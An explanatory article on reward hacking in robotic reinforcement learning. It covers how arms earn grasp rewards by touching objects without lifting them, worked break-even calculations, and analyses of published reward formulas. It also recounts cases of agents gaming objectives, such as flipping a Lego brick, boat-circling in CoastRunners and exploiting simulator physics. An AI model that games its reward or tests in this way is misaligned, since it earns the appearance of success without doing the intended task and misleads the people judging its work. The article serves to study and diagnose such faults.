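# Reward hacking in robotics: how a robot earns a grasp reward without grasping, and why the fault is hard to diagnose

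## What is a reward function, and when does a robot count as hacking it?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula called the reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total score. For a robot arm, an engineer usually writes the formula as a short piece of code. It stands in for a task that is easier to describe than to program, such as "pick up the cube". Reward hacking occurs when the robot scores well on the formula without doing the task. In the standard example, an arm that should lift an object earns the reward for grasping by touching the object without picking it up.

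### How an arm learns from reward

Many times a second, a robot arm in training takes in an observation, and its policy (the learned rule that maps observations to actions) selects an action. *AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated seven-jointed arm to assemble nuts, gears and plugs. Its policy receives the state of the joints and a cloud of points on the surfaces of the parts, and 25 times a second it outputs a target for each joint and a command for the gripper. An episode is one attempt at the task, from reset to time limit or termination. In *FOCUS* (Grigorov, Darvish and Vijaykumar, 2026), a simulated arm had five seconds per episode and took 50 actions a second, so one attempt to lift a cube consisted of 250 actions.

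After each action the reward function pays out a number, $r_t$. The return is the sum of these numbers over the episode, usually with a discount on later ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Grigorov and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.998, so a reward at the last of the 250 steps counts for about 61% as much as the same reward at the first.

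Training maximises the average return over many episodes with varied starting positions. The policy acts with some randomness, and the algorithm uses only the resulting returns to make actions that did better than expected more likely. If two behaviours earn the same return, nothing in the algorithm favours the one the engineer intended.

### The reward and the task metric

The engineer judges the trained robot by a separate task metric, which measures the result the engineer wants, such as the share of episodes in which the robot lifts the object and holds it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that use language models to write rewards, gives the example of a robot that must pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward function is the sum of three terms, for reaching, lifting and holding. The task metric is the rate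 of successful two-second holds, so eight successes in ten test episodes give 0.8. The paper traces this distinction to Singh and colleagues, who in 2009 distinguished the reward that an agent learns to maximise from the "fitness" that its designer uses to judge how useful that reward was.

A proxy reward stands in for the task metric during training. The code that Grigorov and colleagues published for their cube-lifting task includes both. The proxy consists of six terms for reaching, grasping, lifting and carrying, with weights between 5 and 16. The metric, success rate, is a seventh term with a weight of $10^{-16}$, which lets the software record it with practically no effect on training.

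Task metrics can be much stricter than the word "lifted" suggests. *Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) tested an arm that moved household objects in simulated scenes. An episode counted as a success only if the object reached its goal and the gripper let go of it. The object also had to stay within 5 mm horizontally and 3 mm vertically for the final second, and the arm could not shift neighbouring objects by more than 1 cm.

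### Why designers pay for partial progress

An engineer could train directly on success with a sparse reward, which the robot receives only when it completes the task. This leaves little room for the reward to differ from the metric. But an untrained policy moves more or less at random, and random motion almost never lifts anything. To lift the cube, the hand has to come down around it, the fingers have to close with the cube between them, and the arm has to rise while they stay closed.

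Suppose the hand ends up around the cube in one episode in 50, the fingers close at the right moment in one in 20 of those, and the arm then rises with the fingers shut in one in 20 of those. Only one episode in 20,000 earns any reward. The rest return zero, so the algorithm receives the same reward for a near miss as for a hand waving at the far end of the table. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) says that a binary signal "provides little gradient for exploration".

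A dense reward also gives points for partial progress, such as approaching or touching the object. The simulation toolkit robosuite offers both kinds for its cube-lifting task. The sparse version gives 2.25 points once the cube is off the table. The dense version gives up to 1 point for bringing the hand close to the cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it.

Current work uses the same components. The reward in *See to Reach, Feel to Grasp* (2026), which trains a human-like robotic hand, has separate terms for contact with the inner surface of the hand, the object's height and a stable hold. Chopra and colleagues use a reward that increases by stage, with up to 1.2 points for approaching the object, 4 to 5 for grasping it, 5 to 5.9 for lifting it and 10 for finishing the task, before penalties.

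Rewarding partial progress can greatly speed up learning. In simulated pick-and-place without obstacles, *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) reports that training with a sparse reward took about 700,000 to 750,000 steps to pass 90% success, while training with a dense reward took roughly 180,000 to 220,000. Both ended up near 100%, so in this case the dense terms only sped up learning.

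The drawback of partial rewards is that each one contains a guess about how the robot should do the task. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and judged that 13 used rewards of this kind, such as one for staying near the centre of the lane, though a good driver would sometimes do otherwise. Their advice, condensed from the standard textbooks, is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

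Recent results make that advice easier to follow. Zhang and colleagues compared a binary success reward, plus a small penalty on violent motion, with the same reward plus two dense terms, one for reaching the part and one for aligning it. With about 256,000 simulations running in parallel, a single policy for 20 assembly tasks reached 97.4% success with the binary reward and 77.4% with the dense one. When they trained a separate policy for each task, at a smaller scale, the average success rates were much closer, at 81.4% and 78.3%. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from using dense terms to train one policy on very different parts, and the result does not show that dense rewards are bad in general.

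The binary reward was also easier to earn because many training episodes began with the part already in the gripper or half assembled, so success was often only a few movements away. *FlashRFCL* (2026) instead uses one demonstration per task, and it came close to 100% success within an hour on a set of simulated sparse-reward tasks that includes picking up a cube. For an engineer with neither demonstrations nor convenient starting positions, rewarding the robot for touching the object is still the obvious thing to try.

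### What counts as hacking

Reward hacking means obtaining high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the intended task. It is also called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They attribute the error to the specification, which for them includes the training environment as well as the reward, and not to the learning algorithm. For someone testing algorithms, an unforeseen route to high reward is a good sign, because algorithms are meant to find such routes.

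A return that climbs during training while the success rate stays near zero should raise suspicion of reward hacking. If both stay low, as with an arm that flails beside the table, the robot has failed to learn rather than hacked its reward.

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) reproduces feedback on such a run, in which the task was to lift a cube by 20 cm. The success rate stayed at 0%, yet the arm appeared to have learned to grasp the cube reliably.

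Even that case is ambiguous, because a reward is only high compared with something else, and two different failures look the same on video. If holding the cube on the table earned more than lifting it would have, the reward was misspecified and the arm found the best behaviour available under it. If lifting would have earned more but the arm rarely or never tried it, training stalled before the arm learned to lift, and some people would hesitate to call that hacking.

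Reward tampering is a separate problem. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term only for an agent's improper influence on the process that produces its reward. The agent can interfere with either the reward function itself or the information that reaches it. A robot would do the first by overwriting the file that computes its reward, and the second by jamming a fingertip sensor so that it always reported contact. An arm that touches a cube to set off a working contact sensor does neither, because the code runs as written, the reading is correct, and the engineer deliberately rewarded contact.

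Terminology varies between papers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses "reward hacking" as the umbrella term for "reward gaming" and "reward tampering". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classifies one case as gaming, though it fits Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering. In that case, an agent that should water tomatoes can instead enter a cell that alters its own observations, and it collects the maximum reward for staying there.

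The distinction is usually easy to apply to robot arms. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent in a sealed simulator cannot affect its own task specification, whereas one acting in the real world might.

### Why training runs in simulation

Most of this training runs in a simulator, partly because it takes so much practice. Chopra and colleagues trained each policy for about three million steps, each lasting a tenth of a second of arm time. A single real arm would have to move nonstop for three and a half days to do the same, plus the time someone spends putting the object back. In its main comparison with separate policies, the shared policy of Zhang and colleagues had roughly 65 years of arm time, which took 410 hours of computing on graphics processors. Grigorov and colleagues note that real trial and error is also expensive and can be dangerous. A simulator can reset a scene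 immediately and run thousands of copies side by side.

The simulator is also useful for rewards because it holds the exact positions of the cube and the gripper, and the force at each point of contact. Grigorov and colleagues call such values privileged because the robot does not have them at test time. Their finished policy uses colour and depth images, joint readings and the robot's previous action.

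The reward function can still use the privileged values because it runs only during training. In their code, one of the checks for lifting just tests whether the cube's height exceeds 4 cm. On a real workbench, someone has to estimate that height from a camera or fit a sensor to measure it, and an error in the estimate makes the reward wrong.

Even with exact values, the engineer must still choose what to compute from them. The "grasp reward" in the same cube-lifting code is given for closing the fingers when the hand is within 7 cm of the cube, with no test for contact. In the lifting task of *Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation in Obstructed Environments* (2020), a grasp counts as successful when both fingers touch the object. Both rewards have separate terms for lifting, but neither grasp term depends on whether the object has left the surface.

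## How can a robot earn a grasp reward by touching an object without lifting it?

When a robot arm touches a cube but never lifts it, the reward may be misspecified, so that touching earns more than lifting. The cause may instead be an exploration failure, in which lifting would earn more but the arm rarely manages it. A third possible cause is measurement error, in which the system records a grasp or lift when the hand is empty. A small invented example shows how each one arises.

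### A worked example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an episode lasts 100 steps, numbered 0 to 99, and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The arm earns 0.25 per step while the gripper touches the cube, which is possible from step 20. It earns another 1.0 per step while the cube is off the table, which is possible from step 40.

| Behaviour | Contact reward | Lift reward | Return |
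|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the cube until the end | 80 × 0.25 = 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Lifts the cube at step 40 and holds it | 80 × 0.25 = 20 | 60 × 1.0 = 60 | 80 |
| Tries to lift at step 40 and knocks the cube away | 20 × 0.25 = 5 | 0 | 5 |

On paper this is a sensible reward, since a successful lift earns four times as much as touching. The trouble is that an arm early in training rarely succeeds. If an attempt works with probability $p$, its average return is

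$$80p + 5(1-p) = 5 + 75p,$$

which is more than 20 only when $p$ is above 0.2. A beginner that succeeds one time in 20 averages 8.75, less than half of what it would get by leaving its fingers on the cube.

The training algorithm responds to this difference. Suppose the policy usually touches the cube and occasionally attempts a lift. One attempt in 20 earns 60 more than touching, and the other 19 each earn 15 less. On average, an attempt changes the return by 0.05 × 60 − 0.95 × 15 = −11.25, so the algorithm makes the policy attempt lifts less often. The arm then gets less practice at lifting, and $p$ stays low.

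The rare successes do encourage further attempts. If the algorithm identifies the movements that made them work, $p$ can pass 0.2 before the attempts stop. The outcome can therefore depend on chance, particularly on the seed, the random starting point of a training run. Grigorov and colleagues trained each method on their cube-lifting task with two seeds. When the policy received exact simulator values throughout, one run reached 50% success and the other never did. Both runs used the same reward, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference.

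The break-even point has a simple form when a failed attempt forfeits everything that would have followed. If touching earns $c$ per step and a lifted object earns a further $\ell$, lifting is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+\ell}.$$

In the example this is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. Neither the number of steps left nor discounting changes this value, because both behaviours earn their rewards over the same steps.

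The result depends as much on what happens after a failed lift as on the reward weights. Suppose the cube stays within reach and the arm is touching it again ten steps later. The failed attempt then earns 17.5 instead of 5, and the break-even success rate drops to 4%. A beginner that succeeds 5% of the time would do slightly better by trying to lift. With the same rewards, an arm could learn to lift a heavy block that stays in place but get stuck just touching a ball that rolls away.

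Some designers deliberately add a penalty for failure. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary search to design robot hands and trained a policy for each one. Its picking task deducts 10 points and ends the episode if the robot drops a held object. Touching the object earns at most 1.6 points per step, and lifting it and holding it still adds up to 12 more per step. Ignoring the smaller terms, with 100 steps left, trying to lift earns more than just touching if the chance of success is above about 12%, almost the same threshold as without the deduction. With 10 steps left, the threshold rises to 18%. The best design picked up and held objects 99% of the time in simulation, so the deduction evidently did not stop it from learning.

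### When touching is the best-paid behaviour

With one rule changed, the arm no longer earns a reward at each step for keeping the cube in the air. Instead, completing a lift at step 60 ends the episode and earns the arm a one-off bonus, $B$.

Touching throughout still earns 20. Lifting earns 10 for the 40 steps of contact before step 60, plus the bonus, for a total of $10 + B$. If $B$ is below 10, it doesn't make up for the 40 steps of contact reward lost by lifting, so the arm earns less by completing the task. More practice will not help, because an arm that lifted perfectly every time would still earn less than one that only touched.

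A bonus just above 10 makes a successful lift earn more than touching, but an arm that is still learning fails too often to benefit from trying. If failed attempts still earn 5, the average return from trying is $5 + (5 + B)p$, where $p$ is the chance of success. With $B = 20$, the arm has to succeed more than 60% of the time before lifting is the better choice. Bringing that threshold back to the original rule's 20% requires a bonus of 70. So a reward can be correct, in that the intended behaviour earns the most, and still make that behaviour very hard to learn.

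The rule also rewards stalling, because an arm that could complete its lift at the last step would collect 19.75 for contact as well as the bonus.

*Benchmarking Action Spaces* uses a similar ending, and the same arithmetic applies to it.

In the simulated picking task in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), each episode ends when the arm has raised a block to 17 cm or when time runs out. One reward term, with a weight of 4, grows as the block nears a target 20 cm above its starting position. Holding an upright block just below 17 cm, about 3 cm from the target, would earn the robot roughly 87% of that term at every remaining step. Completing the lift stops this reward, so some other part of the training, such as a bonus or discounting, has to make finishing worthwhile.

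Discounting helps because it shrinks the later contact rewards that the arm gives up. In the example with the bonus, a discount factor of 0.95 lowers the minimum $B$ from 10 to about 4.4.

The total reward for touching also depends on the control rate, which is the number of actions the robot takes per second. If the engineer doubles this rate without changing the weights, the same 100-step episode becomes 200 steps long. Touching then earns 40, and $B$ has to exceed 20. *See to Reach, Feel to Grasp* avoids this by multiplying its task rewards by the duration of a step, so the robot in effect earns them per second.

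### When the grasp signal is wrong

So far, the contact and lift signals have been accurate. But a simulator has no built-in test for a grasp. Someone has to define one from positions and forces, and the hand may meet that definition while holding nothing.

One common shortcut is to test whether the fingers are close to the object, as Grigorov and colleagues do in their cube-lifting code. If an engineer treats this test as proof of a grasp, a hand can earn the reward by closing on empty air beside the cube. *Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment* (2025) combines a distance test with a contact test. Its grasp reward switches on when all fingertips are within 6 cm of their contact points, but the contact part of that reward then depends on how many fingertip segments collide with the object.

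Testing for contact is stricter, but a single finger can still pass by pressing on top of a cube or pushing it from the side, neither of which can lift it. *GOTT* (2026), which trains one grasping policy for several robot hands, therefore requires the thumb and at least one other finger to touch the object at the same time. Each must press with more than 0.05 newtons, about the weight of a 5-gram object. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) gives a three-fingered hand one point per touching finger, before weighting. The hand moves on to the lifting stage once all three fingers touch, or after 1.6 seconds if at least two do. Even a correct test of this kind passes when the hand pinches an object firmly but leaves it on the table.

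Height tests fail in their own way. In a well-known case, an arm turned a Lego brick over instead of lifting it, because the reward measured the height of the brick's underside. Measuring at the centre does not remove the problem if the threshold is low. *GS-Playground* (2026), a simulator for training robots from camera images, includes a cube-picking task in which the cube counts as lifted once it is 5 mm above its initial height and the gripper has reached it. Tilting a cube of side $s$ onto one edge raises its centre by

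$$\frac{\sqrt{2}-1}{2}\,s \approx 0.21s.$$

If the task measures height at the cube's centre, any cube wider than about 2.4 cm could pass the height check when tilted with one edge still on the table. This is a calculation from the published formula, and the paper does not report a robot doing it. Tilting would not earn the separate 10-point term for bringing the cube to its target.

In the worked example, a false contact signal adds at most 20 points to the reward, and a false lift signal adds 60 more. An arm that could tilt the cube at step 40 and keep it tilted would earn all 80.

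The simulator's physics can also be wrong. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that grasping policies frequently exploit physics that differs from the real world, typically unrealistic friction. The object then does rise in the simulator, so both the signal and the task metric are correct there. The failure appears only when the policy runs on a real hand.

### Why the three causes look alike

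In each version of the example, a video can appear to show a gripper resting against a cube until time runs out, and the return can be 20. The cause could be that the arm never learned to lift, that the bonus is too small, or that a faulty contact signal is true when the hand is hovering a few millimetres away.

Summary numbers can leave out even more than video does. *RDA* (2026) describes a system that revises rewards after examining what the robot did. The paper criticises Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes the reward code, for ignoring the robot's movements, which makes "distinct failure modes appear numerically identical".

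*GOTT* uses a reward with a contact term, a lift term and small bonuses for leaving the object where it started on the table, and it reports two experiments that each remove one term. Without the lift term, the hand could still earn points for touching the object and keeping it still, but not for lifting it, so the reward was misspecified by design. Without the contact term, the hand could still earn points for lifting but got none for making contact first, which looks more like an exploration failure. Average success fell below 2% in both experiments, so an engineer who saw only the success rate could not tell which term was missing.

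Each cause needs a different remedy. A larger lift bonus corrects a reward that ranks touching above lifting, but it doesn't fix a contact signal that comes on too early. If the lift signal is faulty, a larger lift reward raises the robot's score for the exploit. An engineer has to test the reward itself to separate the causes, for example by scoring a scripted lift.

### How published grasp rewards are built

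Recent grasp rewards combine the same kinds of terms as the example, but they have more of them and their totals are less obvious. Working out how much a robot could earn by touching alone requires checking the range of each term and whether the robot receives it at every step or only once.

Foong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HANDFUL*, trained a four-fingered hand to pick up a block with some of its fingers and keep the others free for a second task, such as pressing a button. Leaving out the penalties, their grasping reward at each step is

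$$r_t = 2.0\,r_{\text{reach}} + 2.5\,r_{\text{grasp}} + 7.5\,r_{\text{active}} + 40\,r_{\text{lift}}.$$

The four terms are

$$r_{\text{reach}} = 1 - \tanh(5d_{\text{palm}}), \qquad r_{\text{grasp}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \mathbf{1}(d_i < 0.05),$$

$$r_{\text{active}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} e^{-20 d_i}, \qquad r_{\text{lift}} = 1 - \tanh(5d_{\text{goal}}).$$

Here $M$ is the set of contact points on the palm and the grasping fingers, and $d_i$ is the distance in metres from point $i$ to the block. The other two distances are from the palm to the block and from the block to its goal in the air. The grasp term is the share of contact points within 5 cm of the block.

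Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the three that depend on the hand's position add up to at most 12 per step. None of them requires contact. If the palm and all the contact points stayed 2 cm from the block, the hand would earn about 9.3 per step, or roughly 700 over a 75-step episode.

The lift term is also above zero while the block sits on the table. If the goal were 20 cm above the block, a hand that did nothing would earn about 9.5 per step from the lift term, and raising the block all the way would add 30.5. If a failed attempt put the block permanently out of reach, an attempt would need about a 28% chance of success (12 / 42.5) to break even.

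This reward has two strong protections against touching without lifting. Lifting is by far the largest term, and episodes continue after a success, so the hand loses no reward by succeeding early. Foong and colleagues also test success separately, requiring the block to be off the table and within 3 cm of the goal, with all the grasping fingers close to the block. Their nine grasping policies passed this test in an average of 94.7% of simulated attempts.

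*GS-Playground* uses very different proportions. Its cube-picking reward has a weight of 20 for closing the gripper near the cube, 8 for lifting the cube and 10 for reaching the target. It also has a weight of 5 for the gripper being near the cube and another 5 for the cube being near its target. If all of these terms apply at every step, closing the gripper beside a cube on the table earns up to 25 per step, and a completed lift adds at most 23. Under the same harsh assumption about failure, the arm would have to succeed about half the time for lifting to earn more.

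#### A grasp reward with no lift term

OmniGibson is the simulator behind BEHAVIOR, a Stanford benchmark of household tasks. The code for OmniGibson's *grasp_reward* contains no height measurement at all. Without its penalties for collisions and large movements, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} g + k\,e^{-d_{\text{torso}}} & \text{if the simulator lists the object as in the hand,} \\ k\,e^{-d_{\text{hand}}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

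The user sets both $g$ and $k$. Before the grasp, the distance is from the hand to the object. After the grasp, it is from the robot's torso to the object, which encourages the robot to bring the object close to its body.

Touching an object earns $g$ only if the touch is enough for the simulator to list the object as in the hand. The robot then earns $g$ at every step, whether or not the object leaves the table. With $g = 1$, holding a cube against the table for 80 steps earns 80 points plus the distance term. This is correct for a task that ends with a grasp, but in a lifting task, the robot's only incentive to raise the object is the reward it gains by bringing it closer to its torso.

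The change of distance can also make hovering near the object more rewarding than grasping it. Suppose $k = 1$ and $g = 0.1$, and the object is 60 cm from the torso. A hand hovering 5 cm from the object's centre earns about 0.95 per step. If it grasps the object, the reward drops to about 0.65, and it reaches only 0.84 after the robot has pulled the object to within 30 cm of its torso.

The code also logs the in-hand signal as "grasp_success". An engineer who used that log as the task metric would be checking the reward against itself, and a robot that never lifted anything could score 100%.

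#### Contact area and upward force

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETac*, trained a simulated hand to pick up objects by touch, without vision. The contact part of their reward is

$$r_{\text{contact}} = (\text{share of hand parts in contact}) + 5 \times (\text{share of surface points in contact}).$$

If no surface point touches the object, the second part becomes −0.5. The term's maximum is 6 per step, but a hand cannot press its whole surface against a small object. With half of the hand parts and a tenth of the surface points in contact, the term is 1.0.

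Most of that disappears once the other terms come in. The hand loses points for its distance from the object, at a rate of 1.0 per metre for the hand and 0.8 per metre for the fingertip distances added together. Once the hand is close enough, it also receives

$$r_{\text{lift}} = 1.5\,(f_z - 2\Delta h),$$

where $f_z$ is the upward force on the base of the hand and $\Delta h$ is how far the object still is below its target height. Take an object 20 cm below the target, a hand 10 cm from it, fingertip distances that add up to 20 cm, and no upward force. The lift term is then −0.6 and the distance terms come to −0.26, which leaves 0.14 per step for touching.

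Lifting the object to the target removes the 0.6 deduction at every step. Success also adds a bonus of 1, while running out of time or dropping the object subtracts 2. If success ended the episode, the 3-point difference between success and failure would equal about 21 steps of touching, and the example with the bonus $B$ would apply directly. If the episode continued, the hand would keep earning the higher reward at each step, so delaying the lift would gain nothing.

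The force term is unusual because it rewards upward force on the hand even when the object does not move. The exploit is limited because a hand that only rose would soon be too far from the object to earn the reward. In simulation, the hand with touch sensors across its front succeeded in 84% of attempts on average over four objects.

#### Rewards the robot receives once

The danger in the worked example comes from collecting the contact reward again and again. Unni Krishnan, Rengarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations*, removed that possibility by giving the policy a single decision per episode. It receives a set of points on the object's surface and outputs two contact points and an approach angle. A script then moves the gripper in, closes it, lifts and holds. The reward arrives once, at the end:

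$$R = H + 0.3F + 0.4S + N.$$

The lift term, $H$, is the height the object reaches as a fraction of 5 cm, or zero if the fingers are not touching it. The other terms reward finger coverage of the object ($F$), contact points close to its surface ($S$), and similarity ($N$) to a good grasp from Contact-GraspNet, an existing program that proposes grasps.

If each of those three terms ranges from 0 to 1, a grasp that slips could still earn up to 1.7, while the lift itself is worth only 1. The script always tries to lift, so the policy cannot rest its fingers on the object for the rest of the steps. A milder problem remains, because a grasp that resembles the program's suggestions but slips could earn as much as a successful grasp that doesn't resemble them.

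The researchers kept this from affecting their results by counting a trial as a success only if the object rose at least 5 cm with the fingers in contact; "shaping rewards never count as ...". By that measure, Contact-GraspNet's top suggestion succeeded 55% of the time on unfamiliar objects lying flat, and reinforcement learning raised this to 83%.

*ContactExplorer* (2026) limits repeated rewards for a policy that acts many times per episode. In two-handed tasks, its task reward uses the best progress so far, which holding still cannot raise, and progress counts only while the required contacts are in place. For lifting, success is weighted far more heavily than partial progress (4,000 versus 300). This design resembles potential-based shaping, which rewards progress without changing which behaviour is best.

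#### What the formulas can and cannot show

The papers that introduced these grasp rewards do not report that a robot exploited them by touching without lifting, and several report high success rates. The calculations show how much reward a robot could earn by touching, but not that it would learn to touch without lifting. The closest reported failure comes from a comparison in which Foong and colleagues trained single policies to do both halves of a task, with a reward that changed partway through the episode. Those policies often attempted the second half without learning a stable grasp, and on three of the five tasks they never succeeded.

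The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such exploits are rare, because a published reward is usually the version that worked, after the designers had discarded or repaired earlier ones. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning and found that researchers seldom document such cases formally, mostly sharing them as anecdotes. Sixteen of the 26 had not appeared in writing before.

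## What other reward flaws have robots exploited, and why does the pattern recur?

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, did write down what went wrong while they were designing a grasp reward. Working at DeepMind, they trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The reward grew with each stage of the task:

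| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is stacked on the second | 1.0 |

Two smoother terms could fill the gaps between stages. One rose towards 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick, and the other rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards its place on the other brick.

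The grasp stage tests the brick's height rather than the grip itself, on the assumption that this height is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

The researchers trained ten policies on each of four versions of the reward to see which terms mattered. With the stacking reward alone, the arm made no progress. Adding the grasp reward taught it to grasp, but slowly. Adding the reaching reward as well made it grasp much sooner, but it got no further. Only the version with the smoother terms led to stacking. The trained policies eventually stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts.

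An arm that learns to grasp but never stacks has the same problem as one that touches but never lifts, one stage later. Successful policies had returns above 100, so the arm must have collected the stacking reward at every step after it finished stacking. If each stage's reward replaces the one before, holding the brick for the whole episode would earn at most 37.5. Stacking therefore earned far more than holding, so the stall looks like an exploration failure.

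Popov and colleagues also describe three unexpected failures from the design process. The arm flipped the brick over, held it without stacking it, or picked it up with a grip unsuitable for stacking. The failures have different causes, and robots in other studies have exploited similar flaws.

### Faulty measurements

The arm flipped the brick because the grasp reward used the wrong reference point on it. Flipping the brick raises some points on it, so the arm could collect the grasp reward without grasping anything.

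Krakovna and colleagues, also at DeepMind, describe the reward differently. They say the arm was rewarded for the height of the brick's underside while it was not touching the brick, and it flipped the brick instead of stacking it. The two accounts imply different repairs. If the fault was in the test for a grasp, moving the reference point might have been enough. If the height of the underside was supposed to represent a finished stack, the reward needed more conditions. Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring the brick's top to be above its underside, and the underside to line up with the top of the other brick. The 2017 paper is the first-hand account, but it describes the problem in only part of a sentence.

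A measurement can also depend on an unstated condition. Dharna and colleagues include an account from Batra and colleagues, who trained a simulated humanoid with an algorithm that searches for many different gaits. The algorithm classified each gait by the share of time that each foot spent on the ground. The researchers had removed the usual rule that ends an episode when the torso drops too low. The humanoid fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. Its feet hardly touched the ground, although a share of zero had seemed impossible for a walking robot. Foot contact described a gait well only while the robot was upright, a condition the usual rule had enforced.

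In another of their cases, the faulty measurement was a comparison between two robots. Dennis and colleagues wanted to find training conditions automatically that were difficult but manageable. They trained an adversary to apply forces to two simulated robots, and rewarded it for the gap between the robots' returns. A large gap was supposed to mean that one robot struggled in conditions another could handle. Instead, the adversary appeared to tell the robots apart and push one much harder. This widened the gap but made the test unfair, and training failed. The researchers never fully worked out how the adversary distinguished between the robots.

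Human judgement can fail in the same way. In one experiment, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

### Badly timed payments

One robot arm held its brick without stacking it, even though no measurement was faulty. Popov and colleagues explain that the grasp reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began, so the arm had to give up a steady reward to finish the task.

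With the rewards in the table, the gap alone would be a small obstacle. The arm would lose 2.5 points over ten steps without reward, and four steps at the stacking rate would more than make up for that. Failed attempts are a larger obstacle. If every failure put the brick out of reach for good, the arm would need to succeed more than one time in four to earn more by trying to stack than by holding on. This is the same break-even calculation as for touching and lifting, and the gap raises the threshold further. The weights may also have been different when the failure occurred, since the researchers were still designing the reward.

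Timing also partly explains the unsuitable grip. The arm earned its grasp reward as soon as the brick was high enough, well before its grip mattered. A discounted return includes rewards from later stages only if the policy sometimes reaches them, so a policy that has never stacked a brick has no experience of which grips are better for stacking.

The best-known case of badly timed rewards comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players also earn points for hitting targets along the course. A trained agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there instead of finishing the race. It scored 20% higher than human players on average. A robot could similarly exploit any contact or progress reward that it can collect again after undoing its work.

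### Errors in the simulated physics

A policy can exploit a simulator's errors even when the reward is simple and accurate. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot and a simulation of it. The reward at each step is the distance the robot has moved in the required direction. In early experiments, policies earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, which slid the simulated body forward, but the physical robot could not move that way.

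Lupu and colleagues fixed the problem without changing the reward, by adjusting two settings that control how soft and how damped the simulated contacts are. To check the fix, they sent rapid commands to the simulated motors and watched whether the body still slid. A test like this requires no training, so an engineer can run it before training a policy that could exploit the error.

Ten policies from simulation also ran on the physical robot for ten minutes each. All of them walked in the right direction, but their ranking changed, and the best policy in simulation came sixth. The highest simulated return is therefore an unreliable basis for choosing a policy for a real machine. The best policy in simulation may have been exploiting an error, but ordinary differences between the simulator and the robot could also have changed the ranking.

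Stranger exploits have appeared in MuJoCo, the simulator used in both the Lego and the Open Ant work. Baker and colleagues used it to train teams of agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because agents could move themselves whether or not they were on the ground. The hiders learned to force ramps through the outer wall, where the seekers couldn't use them. In another simulator, a walking robot hooked its legs together and slid.

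#### Physical hardware

Lupu and colleagues point out that training on a physical robot removes this kind of error, because the policy then learns under the real physics. Other kinds of error remain. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to configure real transistors into a circuit that was meant to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. One circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the amplified signal looked stable over that short a time.

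There is less recent evidence from physical robots. *CriticHack* (2026) reports trials on a real arm in which policies trained on an image-based reward moved the wrong object more often than policies trained on a corrected version of that reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue" and gives the example of a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task. This suggests that engineers meet far more cases than they publish. There is also no standard measure for comparing cases. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, says that each reward model's own developers report how well it resists hacking.

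### Why proxies and goals come apart

The note about the brick's height illustrates the pattern. In the behaviours a designer is likely to picture, such as an arm reaching for a brick, gripping it and raising it, the brick gains height only when the arm grips it. Any test that distinguishes success from failure among those behaviours looks like a good test. But the arm can also do things nobody pictured, and some of these can raise the measured height without a grip. The test therefore relies on the assumption that a raised brick has been gripped. Krakovna and colleagues say that designers often leave such assumptions unstated, because they concern details that "simply never occurred to the designer".

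Training steers the robot towards behaviours that earn more reward, including those that earn it without doing the intended task. A flaw that affects one movement in a million would hardly matter if the robot always moved at random. But once the robot stumbles on that movement and earns more reward from it, the algorithm makes the movement more likely, so a movement that was once rare can become common.

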